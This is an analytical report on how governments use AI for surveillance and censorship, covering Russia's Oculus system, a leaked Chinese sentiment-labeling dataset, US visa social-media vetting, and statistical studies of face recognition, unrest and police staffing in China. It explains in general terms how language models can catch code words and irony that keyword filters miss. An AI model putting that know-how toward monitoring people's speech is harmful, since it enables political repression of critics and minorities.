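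Alerts for political conduct predate the refit. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reported that the camera maker Dahua launched a product in 2021 that raises an alarm when someone holds up a banner for a certain time. Dahua deleted its references to the product after the research firm IPVM discovered it. Nobody has established which police forces use it. Police in Songjiang, a district of Shanghai, awarded a contract for automatic alerts on the movements of 26 groups, including Uyghurs, foreign journalists and the staff of major universities. Tracking people because they belong to such groups is repressive however accurate the alerts are.

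A study at China's top police academy found that a patrol robot could cover 80 kilometers and check more than 200 suspects a day, over ten times an average officer's workload, according to Chen in *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources tenfold, study finds*. The government paid for the study to assess demand for such robots, and the field data came from one city, Hangzhou. The comparison covers distance and identity checks, which machines do easily, but officers on patrol also make arrests, settle quarrels and take statements.

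In interviews in early 2025, officers at a police station on China's southeastern coast said that face recognition helped them identify and track suspects but did little against telephone fraud, where the offender never passes a camera. Poor light, bad angles and masks interfered with matching, and police had detained someone because of a wrong match, then released the person with an apology. In the crowded former villages inside the city, vandalism left gaps in camera coverage. Some cameras belonged to shops and schools, which had to pay for them and were often reluctant to do so.

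The officers also said that waiting for permission to run a search held up urgent cases, a delay no model would remove. Some got around the permission rule by sharing accounts, which made it hard to trace who had searched for whom. People also used the shared accounts to spy on others for private reasons. A ruler who buys face recognition to depend less on his officers still has to trust those with access to it.

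## Documented cases of language models reading what people say

Road cameras produce counts of vehicles checked and fines sent, but governments that use software to read posts and messages publish almost nothing comparable. Outsiders know about Russia's monitoring mostly from hacked emails, and about China's from an unsecured server, job advertisements and product descriptions. For the United States, there is also sworn testimony and a public inventory of government AI systems. In some of these cases, software does most of the reading. In the American visa cases, officials described an AI program, but the targets who became known in court came from a private website's list.

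### How a language model differs from a keyword filter

A keyword filter can only match the words on its list. If the residents of a town start calling a banned march "the picnic", the filter misses posts that use the code word until someone adds "picnic" to the list, and then it also flags posts about real picnics. A language model can use the rest of the message to distinguish them. For example, a post about a picnic that starts outside the courthouse, to which people should bring masks but no phones, is probably about the march. If the model misses such a post, an official can explain the code word in its instructions, without collecting new examples or retraining it.

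A model can also detect irony that contains no suspicious words. The caption "What abundance!" is praise under a photo of a full shop but mockery under a photo of empty shelves. A keyword filter can catch a slogan in a screenshot if other software extracts the text, but only a model that interprets the photo and caption together could detect the mockery.

This flexibility makes the model's mistakes harder to predict than those of a word list, which an official can read to see what it will block. Matching words is also cheaper than running a model, so censors use both. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, identifies six methods that Chinese platforms combine: keyword filters, automated moderation, ranking rules that bury unwelcome posts, dashboards that track sudden spikes in sensitive topics, account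 restrictions, and human reviewers for borderline cases.

### Russia's regulator and Oculus

Roskomnadzor, Russia's media and internet regulator, planned to replace its keyword lists. In May 2020, a manager at its subsidiary, the General Radio Frequency Center, complained that the center worked inefficiently on social networks, where it had fully automated only the searches for child pornography and suicide content. The center began to build a system called Clean Internet, which would use neural networks to find calls to rallies, insults to state symbols and other banned content. Litavrin and Frenkel (2023) reported this for the news outlet Mediazona in *Inside Russia's internet monitoring*, using emails and documents that a group of Belarusian hackers stole from the center's network in 2022.

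The Russian center's main difficulty was getting the posts. A Chinese platform has its users' posts on its own servers, but the center had to find posts through other companies. Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, limited it to 1,000 automated searches a day and at first refused to allow more without payment. In 2021 Yandex raised the limit to 300,000. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the center set Clean Internet to look for calls to "illegal rallies" about the war.

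Oculus, a companion system for images and videos, is a vision model that also reads the text in pictures. Meduza's *Roskomnadzor sets aside 58 million rubles for system to find banned content* (2022) reports that the center set aside 57.7 million rubles, about $956,000, to build it. In February 2023 an official told the newspaper Vedomosti that Oculus was fully operational and could detect extremist themes, calls for illegal rallies and "LGBT propaganda". The Moscow Times (2023), citing investigative outlets, reported that it could also detect memes that criticize President Vladimir Putin.

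News reports often compare the 200,000 images a day that Oculus is meant to analyze with the hundred or so that people used to analyze by hand. The figures are not equivalent, because the first is a planned capacity and the second describes work by staff, who also analyzed videos, which take longer. Meduza reported the 200,000 figure four months before the system was due, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus* (2023) still attributed it to the developers' plans at the launch. The Moscow Times gives the manual figure as up to 106 images and 101 videos a day.

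Reports also disagree about how many items each employee handled. DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023) attributes about 200 items a day to the regulator's staff, apparently all of them together, while TechRadar's *Russia launches AI monitoring tool Oculus to beef up its censorship machine* attributes over 200 to each employee. TechRadar's figure is more plausible, because one person could handle that many in a day. If an image takes ten seconds and a video takes four minutes (both times are invented), 106 images and 101 videos fill a seven-hour day.

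On that reading, Oculus at full capacity would do the work of nearly 1,000 people. If the figure instead covers the whole staff, the software replaced about one person's work, and almost everything it scans would have gone unchecked before. Either way, people have to check the images it flags. If it flagged 1% of 200,000 images, that would take about ten people at the old pace.

The center has not published an error rate. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which drew up the proposal for Oculus, gave a presentation in which the neural network had labeled the NATO emblem a symbol of the criminal underworld. The institute also wrote a 500-page list of threats for Vepr, a system meant to predict unrest. The list ranges from criticism of the authorities to people who collect their own nail trimmings, so it doesn't show what the system can detect.

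The center still relied on keywords and people while it built these systems. It paid for a commercial service, Brand Analytics, that let it search by keyword and download up to 5 million items a month. Its staff used the service to produce thousands of reports on subjects such as protest sentiment and negative comments about Putin. The reports gave each author's name, city and age as shown on their profile, so authors who posted under their own names had already identified themselves. Employees also watched television programs to look for violations. In 2021, a system meant to take over this work could only collect information such as film titles from public databases.

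### China's leaked dataset

In early 2025 Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a collection of articles on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company. The collection holds 133,000 pieces of content totaling 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, analyzed a small part of it.

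Each article comes with the same instruction for a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories, in a format that other software can process. The highest-priority categories are military matters, current affairs, and social developments ("social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies"). Taiwan's political situation is the only specific example in the list. Most of the articles date from 2024. One is advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police have detained without charge.

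The instruction sorts articles by subject, not by opinion. A bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers counts as military news, and so does an article calling the region around North Korea a "powder keg". The data looks like material for training a censorship model, but a person or another model would still have to decide which articles to delete. The instruction's stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring", an industry that tells clients which stories might cause trouble. Local governments made up 57% of the industry's clients in 2013. China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from Baidu, or whether a regulator or a company had chosen the categories.

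The data is also inconsistent. Articles about officials sentenced for corruption appear under both social developments and current affairs. This does little harm because both categories have top priority, but an official who searched only one would miss some of the cases.

China Media Project concludes that software is taking over labeling that tens of thousands of people used to do. The files support the claim that software can do this work, since a model returns a category when given the instruction. They contain no staffing figures, so they don't show how many reviewers lost their jobs or moved to other work.

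### The reviewers who remain

Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can flag and delete banned material within seconds. Large companies sell this as a service. Baidu's product sorts text, images and video into high-risk and ordinary queues, sends satire, coded language and other doubtful cases to human reviewers, and uses their decisions to train the model further. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a system that can check group chats and nicknames on workplace platforms.

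The claims of speed in these accounts come from the companies that sell the products. Eefung, a smaller firm, says one of its tools makes writing reports on public opinion more than ten times as efficient, but it does not publish the hours saved.

Job advertisements are better evidence of what software cannot yet do, because companies pay the people they advertise for. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers wanted "political acumen" and sensitivity to news, and expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes to its developers. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840).

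At those wages, human review is already cheap. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each post, the invented pace used earlier for Chinese censors, reads about 63,000 posts a month at roughly one cent each, or about $10,000 per million posts. If a cheap model costs $0.10 per million tokens and needs 500 tokens per post, mostly for the instruction, reading the same million posts would cost $50. If the model sends 2% of them to reviewers, human labor adds $200, or four-fifths of the $250 total.

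Ryan and colleagues expect better models to reduce this remaining labor. Such models can interpret more of the satire and code words, but part of the job doesn't depend on reading skill. When the leadership bans a topic, someone has to give the model the new rule before it can apply it. The advertisements do not show whether total employment is rising or falling. More than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting or supplying censors in 2025, according to research that Ryan and colleagues cite.

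Prosecutors also use language models, which affects the later and more expensive steps of enforcement. An AI system for offenses such as theft and dangerous driving reportedly cuts the time prosecutors in Anhui province spend reviewing cases by 50–70%. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the model's recommendation must explain why and complete an approval form, which gives busy prosecutors a reason to agree with the model. These are ordinary criminal cases, and Ryan and colleagues do not report how the systems handle prosecutions for speech.

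### Monitoring in minority languages

One of the job advertisements asked for a reviewer who could read Tibetan and Uyghur. Chinese commercial models, including those of the AI company DeepSeek, handle both languages poorly. China's minorities include about 12 million Uyghurs, about 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongols, and fewer than 2 million Koreans. Not all of them use their group's language, so companies have little to gain from building models for these languages. Millions of people therefore post in languages that the main censorship systems cannot filter, which has given them some protection from mass monitoring.

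If a model for one language costs $5 million to build and saves one cent a post, it pays for itself after 500 million posts. A large Chinese-language platform would reach that number quickly, while a Uyghur one might take years. But a government that wants the monitoring for political reasons does not need to recover the money, and the Chinese state is paying for the research. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory's website describes its goal as a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyze text, pictures and video, track topics and give early warnings.

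Ryan and colleagues report that the government is developing such systems and in some cases testing them. Much of their evidence is about aims. Lhasa, the capital of Tibet, announced a project on Tibetan-language models in June 2025, with "long-term stability" among its purposes. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, asked for bids to move a Tibetan model to Huawei servers. The request shows that a model exists, but not that anyone uses it to read people's messages. The Minzu laboratory also aims to monitor countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, and more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey.

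Models for these languages are likely to make more mistakes, because their developers have less text to train them on. The mistakes would also be harder to catch. A police officer who does not read Uyghur sees only the translation, so if the model translates a joke as a threat, the officer sees a threat. Hiring someone to check the original brings back the cost that the model was supposed to remove.

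### Visa and immigration checks in the United States

In March 2025, unnamed senior officials told Axios that the State Department was starting a program called Catch and Revoke to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* reported that the program would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The department would not comment on the program or its use of AI, according to the Washington Examiner.

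More is known about how officials chose the people they investigated, because a professors' association took the government to trial in July 2025. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified that a group of analysts called the Tiger Team had worked from a list of 5,000 people on Canary Mission, a private pro-Israel website that catalogs students and faculty. The team wrote over 100 reports according to the institute, and about 200 according to First Amendment Watch. The site's contributors had already observed and identified the people on the list, so the analysts only had to look up names.

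John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, testified that criticism of Israel or of American foreign policy could make a visa holder deportable, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The memo on Rümeysa Öztürk, a student whose visa the department revoked, highlighted an opinion article she had written. The government says it revokes visas to protect citizens from supporters of terrorism and antisemitism. But under the Human Rights Committee's test, it would have to show what threat an opinion article posed, and punishing the author without showing this is repressive. Öztürk's name was on the article, so nobody needed AI to identify her.

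The trial does not rule out a separate AI review. In UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the auto workers' union, which also represents many university employees, and two other unions allege that the government uses AI to look for disfavored opinions among all visa holders. They argue that its systems could process the online activity of all 55 million people with American visas. Part of their evidence is a purchasing document in which ICE praised Penlink's tools for analysis that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". That passage is about finding patterns and linking people, and does not show a model judging anyone's opinions. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the case as still in litigation.

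People could do some of this reading without AI. Consular officers must already check the social media of everyone who applies for a student visa. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has proposed collecting account names from more than three million applicants for immigration benefits a year, according to the Brennan Center (2025). If each check took ten minutes, a figure made up for illustration, three million checks would occupy about 240 full-time staff for a year. Checking all 55 million visa holders once would take about 4,400 staff, and checking them every month would take about 53,000. A model would save the most staff time on these repeated checks.

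An entry in DHS's inventory of its AI systems, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, describes a tool that the border agency has used since January 2025. The tool detects and translates text, recognizes objects and images, and shows officers possible matches, which they review by hand. DHS classes it as "high-impact", a label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The agency put the tool into service before completing testing or an impact assessment.

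Since May 2025 ICE has also used a language model to sort tips from the public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* says the model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a category. The tool does not monitor speech itself, but it saves the kind of clerical work that informants' reports created for the Stasi. In both systems a person makes the decision, but people tend to defer to automated output, as Just Security notes in an article on DHS's use of AI.

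ICE paid $5.7 million to monitor social media on a far larger scale with Zignal Labs, a platform that scans eight billion posts a day in more than 100 languages, according to Quartz's *The AI surveillance state isn’t coming. It’s here*. The agency also planned to have 12 analysts in Vermont and 16 in California watch the major platforms around the clock. VTDigger reported that the plan was at first only a request for information from possible contractors, and that work would start in May 2026 at the earliest.

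If 28 analysts each worked 40 hours a week and took a minute to check each alert, they could check about 9,600 alerts a day, or one for every 830,000 posts that Zignal scans. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one post in 100,000, it would produce 80,000 false alerts a day, more than eight times what the analysts could check. They would have to limit their searches to particular people, places or phrases, so ICE can search all eight billion posts but would read only a small fraction of them.

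### Frequency and effect

Which cases are known depends heavily on who has been able to investigate. Litavrin and Frenkel had hacked emails, and the American plaintiffs could question officials under oath. A government that keeps its servers secure and faces no independent courts may use language models just as much without appearing in any report. Many outlets have published the Oculus figures, but this doesn't confirm the 200,000 figure, which comes from the system's own developers. AI companies can see some of this use, and OpenAI has banned accounts that it connected with surveillance, but a company cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

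Measuring a system's effect would require knowing how many posts it flagged, how many of those flags people confirmed, what penalties followed, and an estimate of how many of the same posts officials would have found anyway. None of these cases provides all four. The Tiger Team's figures cover part of the process, from 5,000 names to between 100 and 200 reports, but people did that search.

The effect on people who are never punished is even harder to measure. The unions allege that members have deleted accounts, stayed away from protests and given up leadership posts because they feared losing their immigration status. The government gave them reasons to be afraid that had nothing to do with software. The immigration service announced that its social media vetting "never stops". In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the activist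 Charlie Kirk, and published examples of what they had written. Someone deciding whether to delete a post cannot tell whether a model, an official or nobody will read it, so the announcements could silence people even if the software barely worked.

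## Statistical studies of police staffing, unrest and repression

Local governments in China bought surveillance systems at different times and left records of the contracts. This lets researchers estimate how much unrest and how many police a place would have had without the software, which they cannot learn from case reports. Economists and political scientists have used the differences in timing to study protests, police recruitment and political arrests.

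### Police purchases after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) began with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 in a database kept by China's finance ministry. The sample was narrowed to contracts won by any of 7,837 firms that make face recognition software. Police forces, border and domestic security agencies, and "smart city" offices awarded 28,023 of these contracts. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

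The data on unrest come from GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news articles around the world. GDELT recorded 9,267 cases of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as for a policy change, or threats, such as to boycott.

The researchers compared each prefecture (the level of government between province and county) with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. When a prefecture had more unrest than usual, its police bought more software in the next quarter. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 events, was associated with about 0.7 of an extra contract (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Most prefectures never see such a jump in unrest, since the average is 2.4 events a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before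 the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

A third factor could still explain both, such as a local economic boom that brings labor disputes and a larger police budget at the same time. The researchers therefore used the weather to identify unrest that was unrelated to local politics or budgets. Weather can make it harder for people to gather, or give them a grievance if the government handles a storm badly.

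For each day, the study took 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind, from the weather station nearest each prefecture, and noted whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China. A statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, such as thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. Adding up the daily predictions gave the unrest expected from the weather in each quarter. Police cannot affect the weather, so if their purchases follow this predicted unrest, the unrest probably caused them.

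This method gave an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice as large. That figure is probably too high, because the method splits the data at random and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24. Storms might also affect purchases directly, for instance by damaging equipment. But weather alone, without unrest elsewhere in the country, did not predict purchases.

### The effect on later unrest

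Since police buy software where unrest is common, Beraja and colleagues did not simply compare places that had more and less of it. They tested whether the same weather leads to less unrest where the police already own more software:

unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × (weather × software already bought) + other terms

Here "weather" means the unrest that the weather predicts, and *b* measures how much the software weakens the effect of that unrest. The estimates are 0.92 for *a* and −0.23 for *b*. In a prefecture with an average stock of software, an increase of one standard deviation in predicted unrest therefore leads to about 17 more events. Where the police own one standard deviation more software than average, the same increase leads to about 13, a quarter fewer.

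The researchers ran the same test on other purchases:

| What the prefecture had bought | Cut in the effect of weather | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for police | 25% | Significant at the 10% level |
| Face recognition and cameras together | 62% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Cameras alone | None detected | Rules out a cut much above a tenth |
| Face recognition firms' products for banks, hospitals and schools | 5% | Could be chance |

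(A result is significant at the 10% level if chance alone would produce one as large less than one time in ten.)

If the finding on cameras alone is right, it supports the distinction between collecting footage and reviewing it. A camera that nobody watches may frighten people at first, but the police cannot learn who attended a march until the footage is reviewed. Face-matching software can identify the marchers, but it needs good footage.

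The 62% is only part of the result for software and cameras together. In quarters with average weather, prefectures with more of both had more unrest. They had less only when the weather was much more conducive to unrest than average. One explanation is that governments put the most equipment in the places most prone to unrest, and the weather method corrects for this only in part, because the stock of software, unlike the weather, is not random.

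The researchers checked several other explanations. Places with a history of unrest did not react differently to the weather, and neither did places whose leaders had strong hopes of promotion. Accounting for earlier police hiring barely changed the result. They also cite the last row of the table as evidence that police software, rather than good local government in general, reduced unrest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for police software is so imprecise that its difference from the estimate for banks and schools could be due to chance.

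The measure of software also has problems. It classifies purchases as face recognition based on the seller, and the sellers include camera makers such as Hikvision, so some of the contracts may have been for something else. A system for 30 million people counts the same as a small upgrade, and a contract doesn't show that officers used what they bought.

News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors them. The researchers argue that China has generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that their counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. But King and colleagues found that Chinese censors deleted posts about events that might bring people onto the streets. If police with face recognition also got better at intimidating witnesses, reported unrest would fall more than actual unrest did.

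On balance, the evidence suggests a modest effect on unrest, as Dragu and Lupu's model predicts for advanced surveillance. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their data end in 2020, before police could search footage by typing a description, so the effect of newer systems could be larger.

The purchases also helped the sellers. Firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years (a 49% increase), many of them for commercial customers. Such contracts tripled the likelihood that a firm would begin exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) find that autocracies and weak democracies abroad also tend to buy Chinese systems after unrest.

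### Fewer recruits, and more of them at desks

To study police staffing, Beraja and colleagues used job listings from OffCN Education Technology, a Chinese firm that specializes in public sector jobs. They sorted about 15,500 kinds of position into field work, such as street patrols, and office work. Police hired fewer people in the year after they bought more software. In the online appendix, an increase of one standard deviation in contracts was associated with a decrease of 0.072 standard deviations in recruits. Based on the averages in the article, that is about six fewer recruits a year in a prefecture that would otherwise hire 59. The share of recruits hired for office jobs rose by four to five percentage points.

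Together, these two results imply that almost the entire cut would be in field jobs. Going by the appendix's averages, about 44% of recruits normally take office jobs, so 59 recruits would include 26 for offices and 33 for the field. After the purchase, the 53 recruits would include 26 for offices and 27 for the field. The theory predicted savings among people who watch screens, but if hardly anyone watched the footage before, there were few such jobs to cut. Patrol officers observed people instead, and face recognition does part of that work.

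China has roughly 2 million uniformed police, or about 5,800 per prefecture, so hiring six fewer recruits would shrink an average force by only about 0.1% a year. The estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 13 fewer recruits to no change. The evidence for the shift to office work is firmer.

For the hiring result, the researchers adjusted for the local government's revenue and, in one version, its population, but they did not use the weather as a test. A police department that had just paid for software might have had less money left for salaries and so hired fewer people, even if the software replaced none of the work officers do. A tight budget less easily explains why the remaining jobs moved to offices.

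### More spending and more arrests

Other researchers have found that surveillance increased police activity. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier Chinese system, the Golden Shield Project. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, connected databases of residents to scanners that read identity cards in hotels, internet cafés and train stations, and used keyword software to monitor websites. If someone on a police blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Because software now detected and identified these travellers, officers had more journeys to stop.

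Xu compared county spending on police, prosecutors and courts from 1994 to 2007. By 2005, about 40 of roughly 320 prefectures had completed the first phase of the system. Spending in their counties then rose by 11.6% more than elsewhere. A second method, which adjusts for the previous year's spending, gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Neither figure includes the cost of the system, most of which the central government paid, so the increase was not just the price of the equipment.

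Xu identified the early prefectures from a list of police bureaus that the ministry had commended for excellent work on the project. These bureaus may have been ambitious in other ways and might have won larger budgets anyway. Spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2005, which makes that explanation less likely. But the data cover only two years after the first phase ended, and much of the gap opened in the second year.

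The second phase added street cameras. The government chose 660 pilot counties and districts, which finished their systems in 2008, 2010 or 2012. Xu counted political detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a database kept by a US congressional commission on China. On average, a pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year than it otherwise would have, while the average across all counties was 0.13 detentions a year. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where detentions are most common. Across the 660 pilots, the increase is about 63 known detentions a year. The database lists only cases that human rights organizations heard about, so the true number may be much higher.

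Xu's explanation is that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people has to use public services to keep everyone content. When surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them instead is cheaper. Consistent with this, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system. Police budgets could also have squeezed out other spending, but Xu calculates the shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending. If Xu is right, cheaper surveillance can harm people the police never arrest, because the government has less reason to spend money on them.

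The gap in detentions between pilot and other counties had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed cameras, since the pilots were meant as models for them. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they grow used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying. If so, a study of the first few years after installation will overstate the lasting effect on compliance.

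### The recruitment surge in Xinjiang

The government of Xinjiang, a region in China's far west that is home to the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, bought cameras and hired police at the same time. Zenz and Leibold (2017), in *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*, counted 9,314 advertisements for security jobs in the region in 2015 and 31,687 in 2016. The authorities had installed millions of cameras after deadly riots in 2009, which created a need for people to watch the video, and in 2014 they advertised for such staff for the first time.

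Recruitment then rose much further. Chen Quanguo, who became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, had already built a network of small street-corner police stations in Tibet. According to China Brief's *Chen Quanguo*, also by Zenz and Leibold, Xinjiang advertised 90,866 security jobs in his first year. About 95% were for assistant police, who had less training than regular officers and mostly worked on contract. They were to staff an estimated 7,500 stations, which would take 90,000 people at 12 assistants per station.

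In the samples that Zenz and Leibold checked, about 70% of advertised assistant jobs were filled, with a lower rate in 2017 than in 2016. If the 70% rate held for the whole year, Xinjiang gained about 64,000 recruits, or one for every 360 residents. At the average 2017 salary of 4,700 yuan a month, they would cost about 3.6 billion yuan (roughly $500 million) a year. The Stasi had one employee for every 180 East Germans, but took decades to reach that level.

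Software also gave these police more to do. The region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, combines data about residents and flags people for officers to investigate. Made in China Journal's *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* describes an ethnic Kazakh woman whom police detained in Urumqi in May 2017. She may not know which "micro-clue" of supposed extremism led to her arrest. The police scanned her phone, found that she had been in contact with a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan, and questioned her. Officers had to do all of this themselves, whether the first clue came from a program or an informant. Detaining someone for travel or religious study, without showing that they pose a threat, is also repressive.

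The government had another reason to hire police. Xinjiang's private sector was adding few jobs, and China Brief describes police work as a way to employ poor Uyghurs and have them watch their neighbors. A government with that aim would keep these officers even if software could do their work. Reported attacks became rarer as recruitment grew, but the region was adding police, checkpoints and cameras at the same time and restricting reporting, so nobody can say how much each measure contributed to the decline.

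### Whether automation replaces police or adds them

| Source | System | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | Face recognition | Police recruits | 2013–2019 | About 6 fewer a year per prefecture |
| Xu | Databases and identity checks | Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 1994–2007 | 3.6–11.6% higher |
| Xu | Street cameras | Political detentions | 2006–2017 | 0.1 more a year per county |
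| China Brief | Cameras, data systems and new police stations | Advertised security jobs in Xinjiang | August 2016 to July 2017 | 90,866, nearly 12 times the 2009 number |

The first result seems to contradict the others, but all four can be true.

At 59 recruits per prefecture, the hiring data imply about 20,000 a year nationwide, less than a quarter of the jobs that Xinjiang alone advertised in one year. The data must therefore leave out most contract assistants. A police force could respond to face recognition by hiring fewer regular officers for patrols and more assistants on lower pay, and the data would show only the cut. The finding is good evidence that software changes whom the police recruit as regular officers, but not that it reduces the total number of people doing police work.

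Spending can also rise while recruitment falls. A prefecture with a force of 5,800 that hires six fewer people saves about 0.1% of its wages, which slightly reduces the first term in the cost formula. If the system identifies more petitioners and activists, the extra work of stopping, detaining and trying them raises the third term, and can easily cost more than the prefecture saves.

The difference in scale between the typical prefecture and Xinjiang comes from what each government wanted. Xinjiang's government wanted police on almost every corner, and Chen told officers to respond to any sign of trouble within a minute, which requires people nearby however well the software recognizes faces. The hiring study captures little of this decision because its main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of Xinjiang's police contracts with face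 recognition firms.

Xinjiang's cameras and databases may still have saved labor despite the surge, since the region might have needed even more people without them. Testing this would require records of all police staff, including assistants, by task and before and after each purchase. The existing evidence suggests that software replaces a few patrol officers where the government's aims stay the same, but that police numbers can grow enormously where it decides to watch everyone.

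## Trade and contract data on who sells recognition systems to whom

Chinese firms that won police contracts at home became far more likely to sell abroad. Standard customs codes have no category for AI, so researchers have pieced together the trade from company announcements, news reports, leaked documents and public accounts.

### A count of 1,636 deals

For the trade study mentioned earlier, Beraja and colleagues assembled a database of surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. They started with 1,300 items that Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had collected for an index of AI surveillance, but only 313 described a deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies involved, and of other firms on a list of 2,878 surveillance companies. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from each text, and a person checked the entries.

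One dataset of recognition system sales contains 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 of them and the United States 215. China's lead is proportionally larger in customers than in deals. Among the 100 largest economies, it sold to 83 and the United States to 57. In "smart city" deals, which cover city-wide networks of cameras and sensors, China had 158 and Germany was second with 124.

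The averages below are for the 100 largest economies. The study counts a country as a mature democracy if it scores at least 7 on a widely used scale of political systems that runs from −10 to 10.

| Seller | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

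Mature democracies, which are generally richer, made more than twice as many deals as the rest. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China than from the United States, but nearly two-thirds of their deals were with suppliers from neither country.

### Comparing surveillance AI with other goods

China might lead simply because it exports a great deal of everything. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots and genomic products. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one had sold the other any surveillance AI, and whether it had sold any of each other good. Their estimate is a difference between two differences:

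China's advantage = (China's chance of selling surveillance AI − its chance of selling another advanced good) − (the same difference for other exporters)

The estimated advantage was 47 percentage points after adjusting for distance and the size of both economies. The United States came next, more than 10 points lower.

The comparison with other advanced technology is rough, because the customs categories used for it include steam turbines and radioactive materials. Customs offices also record every shipment, while an AI deal enters the data only if somebody announced it. If Chinese firms publicize their sales more readily than others do, the 47-point figure is too high. The researchers point out that both American and Chinese firms issued press releases about sales to Gulf monarchies. Leaving out American exports also barely changed the results.

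They used the same method to see whom China sells to. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with a plausible range of 2 to 42. American exports showed no such pattern, and a country's politics made almost no difference to whether China sold it other advanced goods.

Across sellers from all countries, these governments were 0.5 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, and 3.8 points less likely to import another advanced good. They import "more" surveillance AI only in the sense that this gap is smaller than the one for other advanced goods.

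The tilt could come from price, from features that suit political policing, from Chinese subsidies, or from Western firms' reluctance to sell. The researchers could partly test the last explanation. Three of the 23 American companies in their data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, the first in 2018. Deals made before 2018 show a smaller tilt in the same direction, so American restraint cannot be the whole explanation.

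### Purchases in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues found that when an autocracy or weak democracy had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, it was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. Purchases did not rise in the two years before the unrest or the two years after. There was no such link for mature democracies, for American surveillance AI or for China's other advanced goods. Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern, which is consistent with governments buying whatever helps them keep control.

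The evidence is moderately strong. Chance alone would produce a result as large as the lowest estimate about one time in 13. The unrest figures, again from GDELT, also include investigations and expressions of disapproval. The data are yearly, so they cannot show whether a contract came before or after a protest in the same year. The trade study also has no equivalent of the weather test that the economists used for Chinese police. A government planning a crackdown might provoke the protests and order the cameras at the same time.

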